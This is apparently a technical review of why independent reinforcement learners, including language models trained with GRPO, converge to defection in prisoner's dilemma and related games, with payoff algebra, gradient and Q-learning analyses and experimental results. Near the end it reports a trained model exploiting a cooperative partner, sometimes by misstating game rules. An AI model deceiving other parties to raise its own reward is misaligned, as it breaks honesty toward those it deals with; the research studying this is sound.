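# Why independent deep reinforcement learners converge to defection in mixed-motive games

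## The games, the learners and what counts as defection

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. An independent learner, or naive learner, updates on its own observations and rewards and treats the other learners as part of the environment. In a mixed-motive game, or social dilemma, all players do better if all cooperate, but each has a reason to defect. When independent learners play these games together, they usually end up defecting, and each gets less reward than if all had cooperated.

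The clearest evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play each other many times. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) randomly initialized pairs of learners and let each follow the gradient of its own expected reward. The pairs learned to defect with high probability. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) ran 100,000 pairs of a simpler learner, which tries small random changes to its strategy and keeps those that increase its reward. About 6% of the pairs settled on mutual cooperation, and the great majority settled on mutual defection.

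Convergence to defection is a tendency rather than a theorem, and some set-ups reverse it. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that a common type of learner, playing against a copy of itself, can move from constant defection to a cooperative strategy if it starts with optimistic enough estimates and explores little. In the two-player experiments that Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) review in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, the same algorithm cooperates or defects depending on how much weight it gives to past experience and to future reward. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners at once and found that the population fell into defection when all learned at the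 same speed but reached stable cooperation when their speeds differed widely. The learner's settings can therefore matter as much as the game, so both need exact definitions.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Four letters stand for the payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, S for cooperating against a defector. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a game as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

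1. R > P: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation pays a pair more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The matrix below, one of their examples, serves as the reference case throughout. It gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

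| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 4 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns a player one more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing its move alone. Each player then gets a reward of 1, but would get 3 if both cooperated.

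Greed is the difference T − R, the gain from exploiting a partner who cooperates. Fear is the difference P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a partner who defects. Both terms describe payoffs, not feelings, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes explicit. The prisoner's dilemma contains both, but either is enough for a social dilemma. The Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) has only fear, so a player who is sure its partner will cooperate does best to cooperate too. Chicken (T = 4, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0) has only greed, so a player who is sure its partner will defect does best to cooperate. Once two learners have reached mutual cooperation in a Stag Hunt, neither can gain by defecting alone, whereas in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma either could.

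Much of the theory uses a special case, the donation game. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. A player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, so greed and fear both equal c. The reference matrix is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 added to every payoff, which doesn't change the incentives. McAvoy and colleagues' figure of 6% comes from a game less favorable to cooperation, with b = 2 and c = 1.

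### Repeated play and four strategies

When the same players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on what happened before, so defection no longer has to be the best reply. The repeated game has many equilibria, some of them cooperative. The payoffs alone do not determine which one the learners reach, a problem known as equilibrium selection, so the outcome also depends on the learning rule.

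Four strategies recur in this literature, and each can be described with a memory of one round. The table shows each strategy's next move after every possible last round, with the player's own move listed first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| Strategy | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
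| Pavlov | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then keeps defecting. It needs only one round of memory, because after that defection the players never both cooperate again, except by accident. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Two Pavlov players therefore return to cooperation one round after a mutual defection, whereas two grim-trigger players keep defecting.

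Reciprocity, r, measures how much more likely an agent is to cooperate after its co-player cooperated than after its co-player defected. Wolfe and Plotkin give tit-for-tat r = 1 and always defect r = 0. An agent that always cooperates also has r = 0, because its co-player's actions don't affect its own.

### Games of many steps

In a matrix game, defection is a single action a player can choose. Deep reinforcement learning experiments mostly use Markov games with partial observations, in which no single action is labelled "defect". In each state of a Markov game, every player picks an action and receives its own reward, and the actions together determine the next state, possibly with some randomness. With partial observations, a player sees only part of the state. In the games of Leibo and colleagues, an agent moves about a grid, sees a window that reaches 15 squares ahead and 10 from side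 to side, and has eight actions, such as stepping left, rotating or firing a beam.

None of these actions is cooperative or defecting in itself, since a step to the left may take an agent towards shared work or away from it. The terms apply instead to the agent's policy, the rule that maps each observation to a choice of action, and one can judge a policy only by the behaviour it produces over time. Leibo and colleagues measure a behaviour, such as how often an agent fires at its rival, and set two thresholds. They classify policies below the lower threshold as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither.

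The two sets of policies define a payoff matrix, whose entries are average long-run payoffs over whole episodes. Two cooperative policies playing each other receive R each, and two defecting policies receive P each. When a defecting policy plays a cooperative one, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game, together with a set of cooperative and a set of defecting policies, in which the payoffs measured from some state satisfy the four inequalities above.

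A two-by-two matrix can represent only two players, so Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, restated the conditions for N players. When k players cooperate, R_c(k) is the average payoff to cooperators and R_d(k) is the average payoff to defectors. Players must get more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, R_c(N) > R_d(0), and more than they would get by cooperating while the others defect. Defectors must also do better than cooperators when few players cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. A Schelling diagram plots R_c(k + 1) and R_d(k) against k, which shows what one more player would get by cooperating or defecting when k others cooperate.

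The definition doesn't specify how to obtain the cooperative and defecting policies, and researchers have done so in different ways. Leibo and colleagues trained one set of agents where resources were plentiful and another where they were scarce. Hughes and colleagues changed the game itself, for instance by making some agents unable to do the shared work. In *SocialJax*, a suite of nine such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) took their cooperators from agents trained on the group's reward and their defectors from agents trained on individual reward. That method counts whatever a self-interested learner ends up doing as defection, so the finding that such learners defect would be uninformative without a separate measure of their behavior. Guo and colleagues provide one for each game, such as the number of polluted river tiles the agents clean.

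Three of these games come up repeatedly:

- **Gathering:** two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a while.
- **Cleanup:** apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply.
- **Harvest:** apples regrow faster where more of them remain, so a group that picks too fast destroys its own supply.

### Individual and collective return

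An agent's individual return is the reward it collects over an episode, and the collective return is the sum over all agents. Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the reference matrix. If both cooperate throughout, each earns 30 and the collective return is 60. If the first defects throughout while the second cooperates, the first earns 40 and the second 0. The first agent's defection raises its own return by 10 and lowers the collective return by 20, to 40, but an independent learner updates only on its own return. If both defect throughout, each earns 10 and the collective return is 20.

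Guo and colleagues trained the same algorithm twice in each of their nine games, once with each agent receiving its own reward and once with all agents sharing the total. Sharing the reward gave the higher return in all nine games, with gaps ranging from 227 versus 144 in an arena version of the prisoner's dilemma to 970 versus 0 in their version of Cleanup. Clumsy play can also cause low returns, but it is a poor explanation of the gap because the same algorithm did well in the same games when the reward was shared.

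### One learner, step by step

At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, collects its own reward and sees the next observation. Then it updates. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect from taking action a in situation s, and after each step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

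In this formula only, r is the reward just received. s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves at each correction; a small α keeps more of what was learned from past experience. The discount factor γ is the weight on reward one step later, and the effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.99, the default used by Leibo and colleagues, the horizon is about 100 steps, while episodes last 1,000.

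For example, an agent in the reference game with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 might rate defection at 20 after a round of mutual cooperation. If it defects, it receives T = 4 and moves to a situation where it rates the best action at 15. The target is 4 + 0.9 × 15 = 17.5, so its estimate for defection falls from 20 to 19.75. The estimate falls even though T is the largest payoff in the matrix, because the rating of the next situation is too low to keep the target at 20. The calculation does not use the partner's payoff of 0.

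The agent must sometimes take actions it does not favour to learn what they are worth. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, it takes its highest-rated action most of the time and explores with probability epsilon. When exploring, the agents in Leibo and colleagues choose at random from all actions, including the highest-rated one, while those in Bertrand and colleagues always take the lower-rated of the two. In a game with two moves, an epsilon of 0.1 therefore produces the lower-rated move 5% of the time under the first convention and 10% under the second, which matters when comparing results across papers.

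In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, Q fits in a table of eight numbers, one for each of the two moves in each of four situations. A grid game has far too many possible views for a table, so the agent uses a deep Q-network for the same goal. The network takes the pixels of the agent's view as input and outputs an estimate for every action, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to shrink the bracketed error in the formula. This lets the agent apply what it learned in one view to similar ones.

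Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values as the source of action and adjust the policy directly. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policy parameters, V₁ is the first agent's expected discounted return and δ a step size, the first agent's update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂), with the gradient taken over θ₁ only.

In practice the agent estimates this gradient from play, making an action more probable when it led to more reward than expected and less probable when it led to less. Modern versions steady the estimate or encourage exploration, but, as *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) points out, they still optimise each agent's own return. The formula holds the second agent's parameters constant, although that agent is changing them at the same time by the same rule.

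## Why each learner's own update points toward defection

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the policy-gradient update lowers an agent's probability of cooperating from every starting point. Repeated play can reverse the direction of the update, but only if the partner already responds to cooperation strongly enough.

### The gradient in a single round

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability x₁ and its partner with probability x₂. Weighting the four payoffs of the reference matrix by their probabilities gives the agent's expected payoff:

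V₁ = 3x₁x₂ + 0·x₁(1 − x₂) + 4(1 − x₁)x₂ + 1·(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 1 + 3x₂ − x₁

The derivative with respect to x₁ is −1, whatever the partner does. The derivative with respect to x₂ is +3, so the agent has much more to gain from its partner's cooperation than from its own defection. But the agent's update leaves out the x₂ term because x₂ is not one of the agent's parameters.

If both agents start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, each expects a payoff of 2. An agent that drops to 0.4 while its partner stays at 0.5 expects 2.1. But if both drop to 0.4, each expects 1.8, so both end up worse off even though each would have gained by dropping alone.

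For any two-player matrix game of this kind, the derivative combines greed and fear, weighted by how often the partner cooperates:

∂V₁/∂x₁ = −[x₂(T − R) + (1 − x₂)(P − S)]

In the prisoner's dilemma both differences are positive, so the derivative is always negative. In the Stag Hunt from the previous section it equals 2x₂ − 1, which is positive when the partner cooperates more than half the time. In Chicken it equals 1 − 2x₂, which is positive when the partner cooperates less than half the time. In those two games, a learner's update can therefore raise its probability of cooperating even if it has no memory of earlier rounds.

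Playing more rounds does not by itself prevent defection. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed a population of agents that play several rounds per episode but cannot condition their moves on earlier ones. In their version of the donation game, cooperating lowers the agent's expected reward in that round by c and has no effect on later rounds. They proved that the average course of learning takes such a population to pure defection from any initial distribution of cooperation rates. The proof covers both pairs that stay together for the whole episode and pairs that change after every round.

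Their equations also give the speed of learning. The agents use the softmax function, the usual choice in neural networks, to turn a numerical score for each action into probabilities. For an agent that cooperates with probability x, this speed is proportional to x²(1 − x)². This is 0.0625 at x = 0.5 and 0.0081 at x = 0.1, so learning slows as the agent approaches full defection. An agent that almost always cooperates also learns slowly, but it still moves toward defection.

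Russell and colleagues found that a learner's update can point toward cooperation if pairs stay together only after mutual cooperation and cooperation rates vary enough across the population. Cooperating then affects whom the agent meets next. Without such a rule, cooperating can affect the agent's future only through the partner's memory.

### The reciprocity threshold

The simplest strategies with memory are reactive ones, which depend only on the partner's last move. An agent using one cooperates with probability p if its partner just cooperated and q if its partner just defected. Its reciprocity is r = p − q. Always defect (p = 0, q = 0) and tit-for-tat (p = 1, q = 0) are reactive, but grim trigger and Pavlov also depend on the agent's own last move.

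Wolfe and Plotkin derive the gradient for two such agents in the repeated donation game. Let x₁ and x₂ now stand for the long-run share of rounds in which each agent cooperates. The argument takes three steps:

1. The partner cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection, and with a probability higher by r₂ after a cooperation. Hence x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.
2. The agent's average payoff in the donation game is bx₂ − cx₁.
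3. Substituting the first expression into the second gives an average payoff of bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

The agent can influence this payoff only through x₁, which rises if it raises either p₁ or q₁. The two components of its gradient are

∂π₁/∂p₁ = (br₂ − c) · x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)

∂π₁/∂q₁ = (br₂ − c) · (1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

where π₁ is the average payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin keep every probability between 0.001 and 0.999, which makes both fractions positive. The sign of each component therefore depends only on br₂ − c. One extra cooperation costs the agent c and brings back br₂ through the partner's response, so selfish learning raises cooperation only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds c/b.

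With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. The table shows what one extra cooperation is worth against five partners.

| Partner | p₂ | q₂ | r₂ | Return, br₂ | Return minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Nearly random | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |

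A learner has exactly as much reason to defect against a partner that always cooperates as against one that always defects, because neither partner responds to what the learner does. At these payoffs, generous tit-for-tat forgives half of all defections, which is exactly the threshold at which an agent facing it earns the same whatever strategy it uses.

The calculation uses long-run average payoffs, so a reward many rounds away counts as much as an immediate one, and the result doesn't depend on the learners being impatient. Discounting makes it harder for cooperation to raise a learner's return, because the partner responds a round after the learner gives up payoff to cooperate.

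The agent's own reciprocity, r₁, affects the size of its gradient but not the sign. Whether an agent gains from cooperating depends on its partner's reciprocity, but neither agent's update includes the benefit of reciprocating. If the partner became more reciprocal, the agent would learn to cooperate more, and the partner would eventually gain. But that gain comes through a change in the agent's parameters, which the partner's gradient treats as constant.

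A selfish learner facing tit-for-tat has a reason to cooperate, but it moves toward cooperating unconditionally rather than reciprocating. Both components of its gradient are positive, so it raises q₁ as well as p₁. Once p₁ is close to 1, further increases in q₁ lower the learner's own reciprocity. If that reciprocity falls below c/b, the partner's gradient turns negative and the partner begins to learn defection.

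### Why new agents fail the test

The random weights of a newly initialised policy network usually give each action a similar probability, whatever the partner's last move, so the network's reciprocity is close to zero. When two such networks play each other, each has a partner whose reciprocity is well below the threshold, so both begin by learning to cooperate less.

Two identical agents that start at p = 0.55 and q = 0.45, the nearly random strategy in the table, each cooperate in half the rounds. Both components of each agent's gradient equal −0.4 × 0.5 / 0.99, or about −0.20. With a learning rate of 0.2, one update lowers p to about 0.51 and q to about 0.41. Reciprocity is still 0.1, but each agent now cooperates in only 46% of rounds.

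As cooperation becomes rarer, q falls faster than p, because the gradient on p is proportional to how often the partner cooperates and the gradient on q to how often it defects. Reciprocity therefore rises as a by-product. For identical agents taking small steps, (1 − p)² + q² stays constant, so p is about 0.36 when q reaches zero. By then reciprocity has grown from 0.1 to 0.36, which is still below 0.5, and neither agent cooperates. p cannot recover after that, because an agent whose partner never cooperates cannot learn how to respond to cooperation.

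A more reciprocal start changes the outcome. If the same two agents begin at p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, they cooperate in half the rounds at first, as before, but their reciprocity is 0.4. It reaches 0.5 while each still cooperates in about 17% of rounds, and cooperation stops declining at that point. The difference in outcome therefore comes from how much each agent's behaviour depends on the other's.

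Wolfe and Plotkin examined a much more varied starting population, with values of p and q spread evenly over their whole range. Only about one in eight of these agents has a reciprocity above 0.5. At b = 1 and c = 0.5, both gradient components are negative for every strategy in that population. They are closest to zero for tit-for-tat, at about −0.16. Even an agent that starts with perfect reciprocity would therefore begin by learning to cooperate less.

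Varied learning rates can still lead such a population to cooperation, because the slow learners keep reciprocating for longer. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, small random disturbances to the updates can also lead a large population to cooperation, but not an isolated pair, which still ends in mutual defection.

A similar argument applies to Q-learning. Bertrand and colleagues consider agents that choose both moves with equal probability in every situation, and find that the only self-consistent set of Q-values then favours defection everywhere. In the reference game, defecting against a partner who chooses at random earns 2.5 on average, while cooperating earns 1.5. Neither move affects what the partner does next, so the expected future return is the same after either. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values are 25 for defection and 24 for cooperation in all four situations. An agent that explores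 heavily at first therefore tends to be a defector when it starts acting greedily.

The early-training argument is about the order in which agents learn things. It does not imply that cooperation would be unstable once agents reached it, and some forms of cooperation are stable in the repeated game.

### Many equilibria, and three fixed points

By the folk theorem, almost any combination of average payoffs in a repeated game can arise in a Nash equilibrium if the players give enough weight to the future and each gets more than it could guarantee for itself. In the reference game, an agent can guarantee itself 1 per round by always defecting. Permanent mutual defection, at 1 each, and permanent mutual cooperation, at 3 each, can both arise in equilibrium, as can many outcomes in between.

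Limiting the agents' memory to one round makes the list much shorter. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, studied two players who take turns learning the best strategy against the other's current one. A strategy that both players share is a fixed point of this process if it is the best reply to itself in every situation. With one round of memory, there are four situations and two possible moves in each, which makes 16 deterministic strategies.

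Usui and Ueda checked all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found three that can form a symmetric equilibrium between two reinforcement learners: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. Bertrand and colleagues identify the same three as the symmetric fixed points of Q-learning in self-play, where an agent plays a copy of itself. Always defect is an equilibrium at every discount factor, but grim trigger and Pavlov require a sufficiently high one.

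The table below covers the reference game at γ = 0.9. Both players follow the same strategy, and one considers departing from it for a single move. The figures are that player's total discounted reward from that move onward. As before, the player's own last move is listed first.

| Shared strategy | Last round | Follow the strategy | Depart once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Any | 10 | 9 |
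| Grim trigger | C, C | 30 | 13 |
| Pavlov | C, C | 30 | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | C, D | 21.1 | 30 |

Under grim trigger, a player who defects once gets 4 and then 1 in every later round. Under Pavlov, the defector gets 4, then goes through one round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. This loses the defector only 0.8 in total, so Pavlov deters defection, but only weakly.

Tit-for-tat fails when a player has cooperated and its partner has defected. A player following the strategy retaliates by defecting, while its partner, also playing tit-for-tat, copies the player's earlier cooperation. The two then take turns exploiting each other, and the player earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. If the player cooperates instead, both return to mutual cooperation and it earns 3 every round. Retaliating is therefore a mistake, and a learner that can find the best reply will stop doing it. The one exception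 in the reference game is at exactly γ = 1/3, where cooperating and defecting are equally good in all four situations.

These results depend on how many rounds the players remember. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) identifies three more equilibria for players who remember two rounds. Some of them use variants of grim trigger and Pavlov, and all three remain equilibria when the players have longer memories. Neither analysis covers equilibria in which the two players use different strategies.

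Learning can stop at any of the three fixed points, but agents that start near random play reach always defect much more easily than grim trigger or Pavlov. An agent can reach always defect by responding to the immediate payoff difference, whereas grim trigger and Pavlov require both agents to develop conditional responses while some cooperation remains. Q-learners can move from always defect to Pavlov under particular initial conditions, but the ordinary gradient does not generally push them in that direction.

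### Experiments with neural networks and language models

The two-agent experiments by Foerster and colleagues fit this account closely. They used payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting a cooperator and −3 for being exploited. This is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, shifted down by 2, so the reciprocity threshold is again 0.5. The discount factor was 0.96, which gives an effective horizon of 25 rounds. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

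Over 50 training runs, the naive learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. Foerster and colleagues got this result both with learners that estimated the gradient of their expected return from sampled games, as deep reinforcement learning does in practice, and with learners that received the exact gradient. Noisy estimates therefore cannot explain the defection. The policies could also represent tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov, so a lack of memory cannot explain it either.

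Foerster and colleagues added a term to each agent's update for how its parameters affect its partner's next learning step, which a naive gradient omits. The game and policy parameterization stayed the same, but the average reward rose to −1.06 with exact gradients and −1.17 with sampled ones, and the agents mostly learned tit-for-tat.

The same study included the Coin Game, which requires a neural network. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points. If both agents take every coin they can reach, their expected score is zero. Naive policy-gradient learners with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, learned to collect coins regardless of colour. Here too, each agent's reward includes the point it gains but not the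 two points the other loses.

These agents all began with no knowledge of the game or of cooperation, whereas language models start with a tendency to cooperate that comes from their training on human text and later fine-tuning. In principle, this tendency could get them past the stage at which new agents fail. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

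They used a multi-agent version of GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning. The models play a group of complete games from the same starting conditions. The algorithm compares the return from each move with the average return in the other games of the group, then makes the text that led to above-average returns more probable. Each player's update uses only that player's reward. The models played ten rounds per episode in three games:

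- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma:** the payoffs were R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. The prompt called the moves A and B and did not name the game, so that the models could not simply recall a known strategy.
- **Split No-Comm:** two players claim shares of hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. If their claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.
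- **Trust-and-Split:** two players divide ten coins. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange messages before they make their claims.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's reward started above the mutual-defection level and fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models improved for a while before they began to play greedily, while the Llama and Gemma models started with poor results and became greedy without improving first. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to claim the maximum of every item, including items they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins.

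The payoffs in Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma make a cooperative starting point especially unstable. Greed is 2 and fear is 1, so the single-round gradient is −1 against a partner that always defects and −2 against one that always cooperates. The more cooperative the two models are at first, the more each gains from an occasional defection and the more strongly the algorithm reinforces it.

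Trust-and-Split shows how large the loss can be. When both players claim all ten coins, each receives five, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other. The roles even out over time, so each player averages 27.5 per round, which is what the independently trained models earned. Models that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of both players' rewards earned 49.9 each, close to the maximum of 50. A player with the losing hand gives up only 5 by leaving the coins alone, and its partner gains 50. If we treat this as a donation game, the threshold c/b is about 0.1, so even a weakly reciprocal partner would make restraint worthwhile, but independent training did not produce even weak reciprocity.

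Fixed-length episodes could themselves encourage defection, because players who know which round is last have no future cooperation to protect in that round, and the same reasoning can then undermine cooperation in every earlier one. Piche and colleagues report, however, that randomizing the length made no difference to their results. In a separate check, the models also played against older versions of themselves, and the prisoner's dilemma reward ended at 1.0 in all three runs, so practice against a wider range of opponents was not enough to prevent defection.

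Piche and colleagues also trained a learner against partners that did not learn, which separates a partner's cooperativeness from its reciprocity. One partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, set to use little reasoning. It generally cooperated in Trust-and-Split but did not reliably punish greed. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which hand beat which. The other partners were trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the other player's returns into account, and played a strategy similar to tit-for-tat. The same selfish algorithm learned to cooperate with them.

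## What changes when everyone is learning at once

The gradients in the previous section treat the partner's strategy as fixed, but in training the partner is learning too. This removes the guarantee that an agent's estimates will converge and can cause cycles, but it does not by itself push agents toward defection. In the repeated game, much of that push arises because the agent's update leaves out how its behaviour affects what its partner learns next.

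### What Q-learning needs in order to converge

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that a single agent's Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1. Besides bounded rewards, the proof needs four conditions:

- **A fixed, finite Markov world:** the average reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action.
- **Endless sampling:** the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
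- **Decaying step sizes:** for each state and action, the learning rates sum to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets both requirements. The steps can then correct any initial error, yet they become small enough to average out noise.
- **A look-up table:** each pair of state and action has its own entry.

When the partner is also learning, the environment no longer meets the condition of being fixed. In the reference game, if the partner cooperates with probability y, cooperating earns 3y on average and defecting earns 1 + 3y, so both averages change whenever y changes. If the agents remember the last round, the partner's policy also helps determine the next state. The proof in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) relies on each update bringing the estimates closer,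 on average, to the optimal values, but those values change as the partner learns.

The agent still controls its own sampling and step sizes, but decaying step sizes can now do harm by making it slow to respond to a late change in its partner. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the agent adapts faster, because a payoff from 20 updates ago has only 12% of the weight of the latest one. But a constant rate violates the condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, so noise never averages out completely. The convergence proof also assumes a look-up table, which deep Q-networks don't use, so it doesn't cover them even when they learn alone.

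Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe Q-learning as misspecified in games because the agent estimates the value of its own actions without accounting for the other agents' actions, which also affect its payoffs. Q-learning would still converge to a best response against partners with fixed strategies, but this is not guaranteed when all the agents are learning.

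### How an estimate goes stale

Suppose A and B play the reference game without memory and consider only the next payoff (γ = 0). Both use a learning rate of 0.1 and play their preferred move 90% of the time.

1. B prefers cooperation. Against this B, A has learned that cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 3.7, so A mostly defects.
2. B finds that cooperating with A pays badly and switches to defection. Cooperating is now worth only 0.3 to A, and defecting 1.3.
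3. A keeps defecting, and six defections bring its estimate for defection down from 3.7 to about 2.6. If A has not tried cooperating in the meantime, its estimate for cooperation is still 2.7.
4. A switches to cooperation, although defecting would earn it 1 more. This raises B's payoffs, so B's estimates are now out of date as well.

If B then stayed the same, A would alternate between the moves while both estimates fell, and would eventually settle on defection. But B may change again before A settles. If both happen to cooperate in the same round, each earns 3 and raises its estimate for cooperation. In this example, the stale estimate makes A more cooperative than an accurate one would. Banchio and Mantegazza show that errors of this kind can keep Q-learners in cycles with high rates of cooperation.

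### What a replay buffer adds

A deep Q-network usually stores its past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. When the environment is fixed, this stabilizes training and makes better use of the data. When the partner is also learning, the buffer also contains results from strategies the partner has abandoned. Watkins and Dayan noted that an agent that reuses old episodes without limit learns the best actions for its recorded sample, which may differ from the best actions in the actual environment.

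If half the buffer comes from a period when B cooperated 90% of the time and the other half from a period when it cooperated 10% of the time, B appears to cooperate half the time. Provided A sampled both moves equally in each period, defecting still looks better in a single round, with an apparent value of 2.5 compared with 1.5 for cooperating.

In repeated play, the mixture of old and new data can hide a change in the partner's reciprocity. Suppose B's reciprocity was 0 in the older half of the data and is 0.8 now. The average over the buffer is about 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5 for cooperation in the donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. A therefore learns to defect against a partner that would reward cooperation. Conversely, a partner that has stopped reciprocating will look reciprocal for a while.

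Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two remedies. One weights each stored experience by the probability of the partner's recorded action under the partner's current policy, divided by its probability when the experience was recorded. If B has gone from cooperating 90% of the time to 10%, an old cooperation gets a weight of 0.11 and an old defection a weight of 9. These uneven weights make training noisy, and calculating them requires the partner's policy, which an independent learner can't access.

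The other remedy adds a "fingerprint" to each experience to show when it was collected. According to *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the fingerprint is the training iteration and the exploration rate. Both remedies made replay workable in a StarCraft combat task, but the agents shared one reward, so the experiment cannot show whether better replay reduces defection. Leibo and colleagues used a simpler workaround in their social dilemmas: they kept only recent experience. They also tested how buffer size affects aggression in Gathering.

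### Why the environment is no longer Markov

If B changed its strategy on a fixed schedule, A could account for the changes by adding a clock to its state. But B's changes depend on what A has done, so a clock is not enough. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent et al., 2011) gives formal conditions under which the environment stops being Markov for an independent learner. To do this, it introduces the concepts of divergent learning paths and the observability of the effects of others' actions.

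Suppose two learners, A and B, each remember only the last round, in which both cooperated. In one history A also cooperated in the ten rounds before that, and in another it defected in all ten. A sees the same state in both cases, but B has learned different things and may act differently next. If B's action affects A's reward or next state, A's current state doesn't contain everything needed to predict what happens next.

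Adding B's Q-values or network weights to the state would remove this problem, but A can't observe them, and a deep network has far too many weights to use as an input. A also has some influence over B, because A's current actions affect what B learns and therefore how B plays later.

### Moving targets without defection

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a change in the partner's policy shifts the values of both moves equally, so defection remains the more valuable move. Two gradient learners therefore move steadily to mutual defection even though each faces a changing partner. Holding one learner's policy fixed would not lead the other to cooperate.

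Matching pennies shows the opposite case, where learning fails to converge and there is nothing to defect from. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match, and loses 1 if they differ. Let u and v be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. Their expected payoffs are 4uv and −4uv, so simultaneous gradient steps of size δ give

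(u, v) → (u + 4δv, v − 4δu).

Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium at u = v = 0 by √(1 + 16δ²). With δ = 0.05, the players circle the equilibrium and move about 2% further from it at every step, until one of their probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

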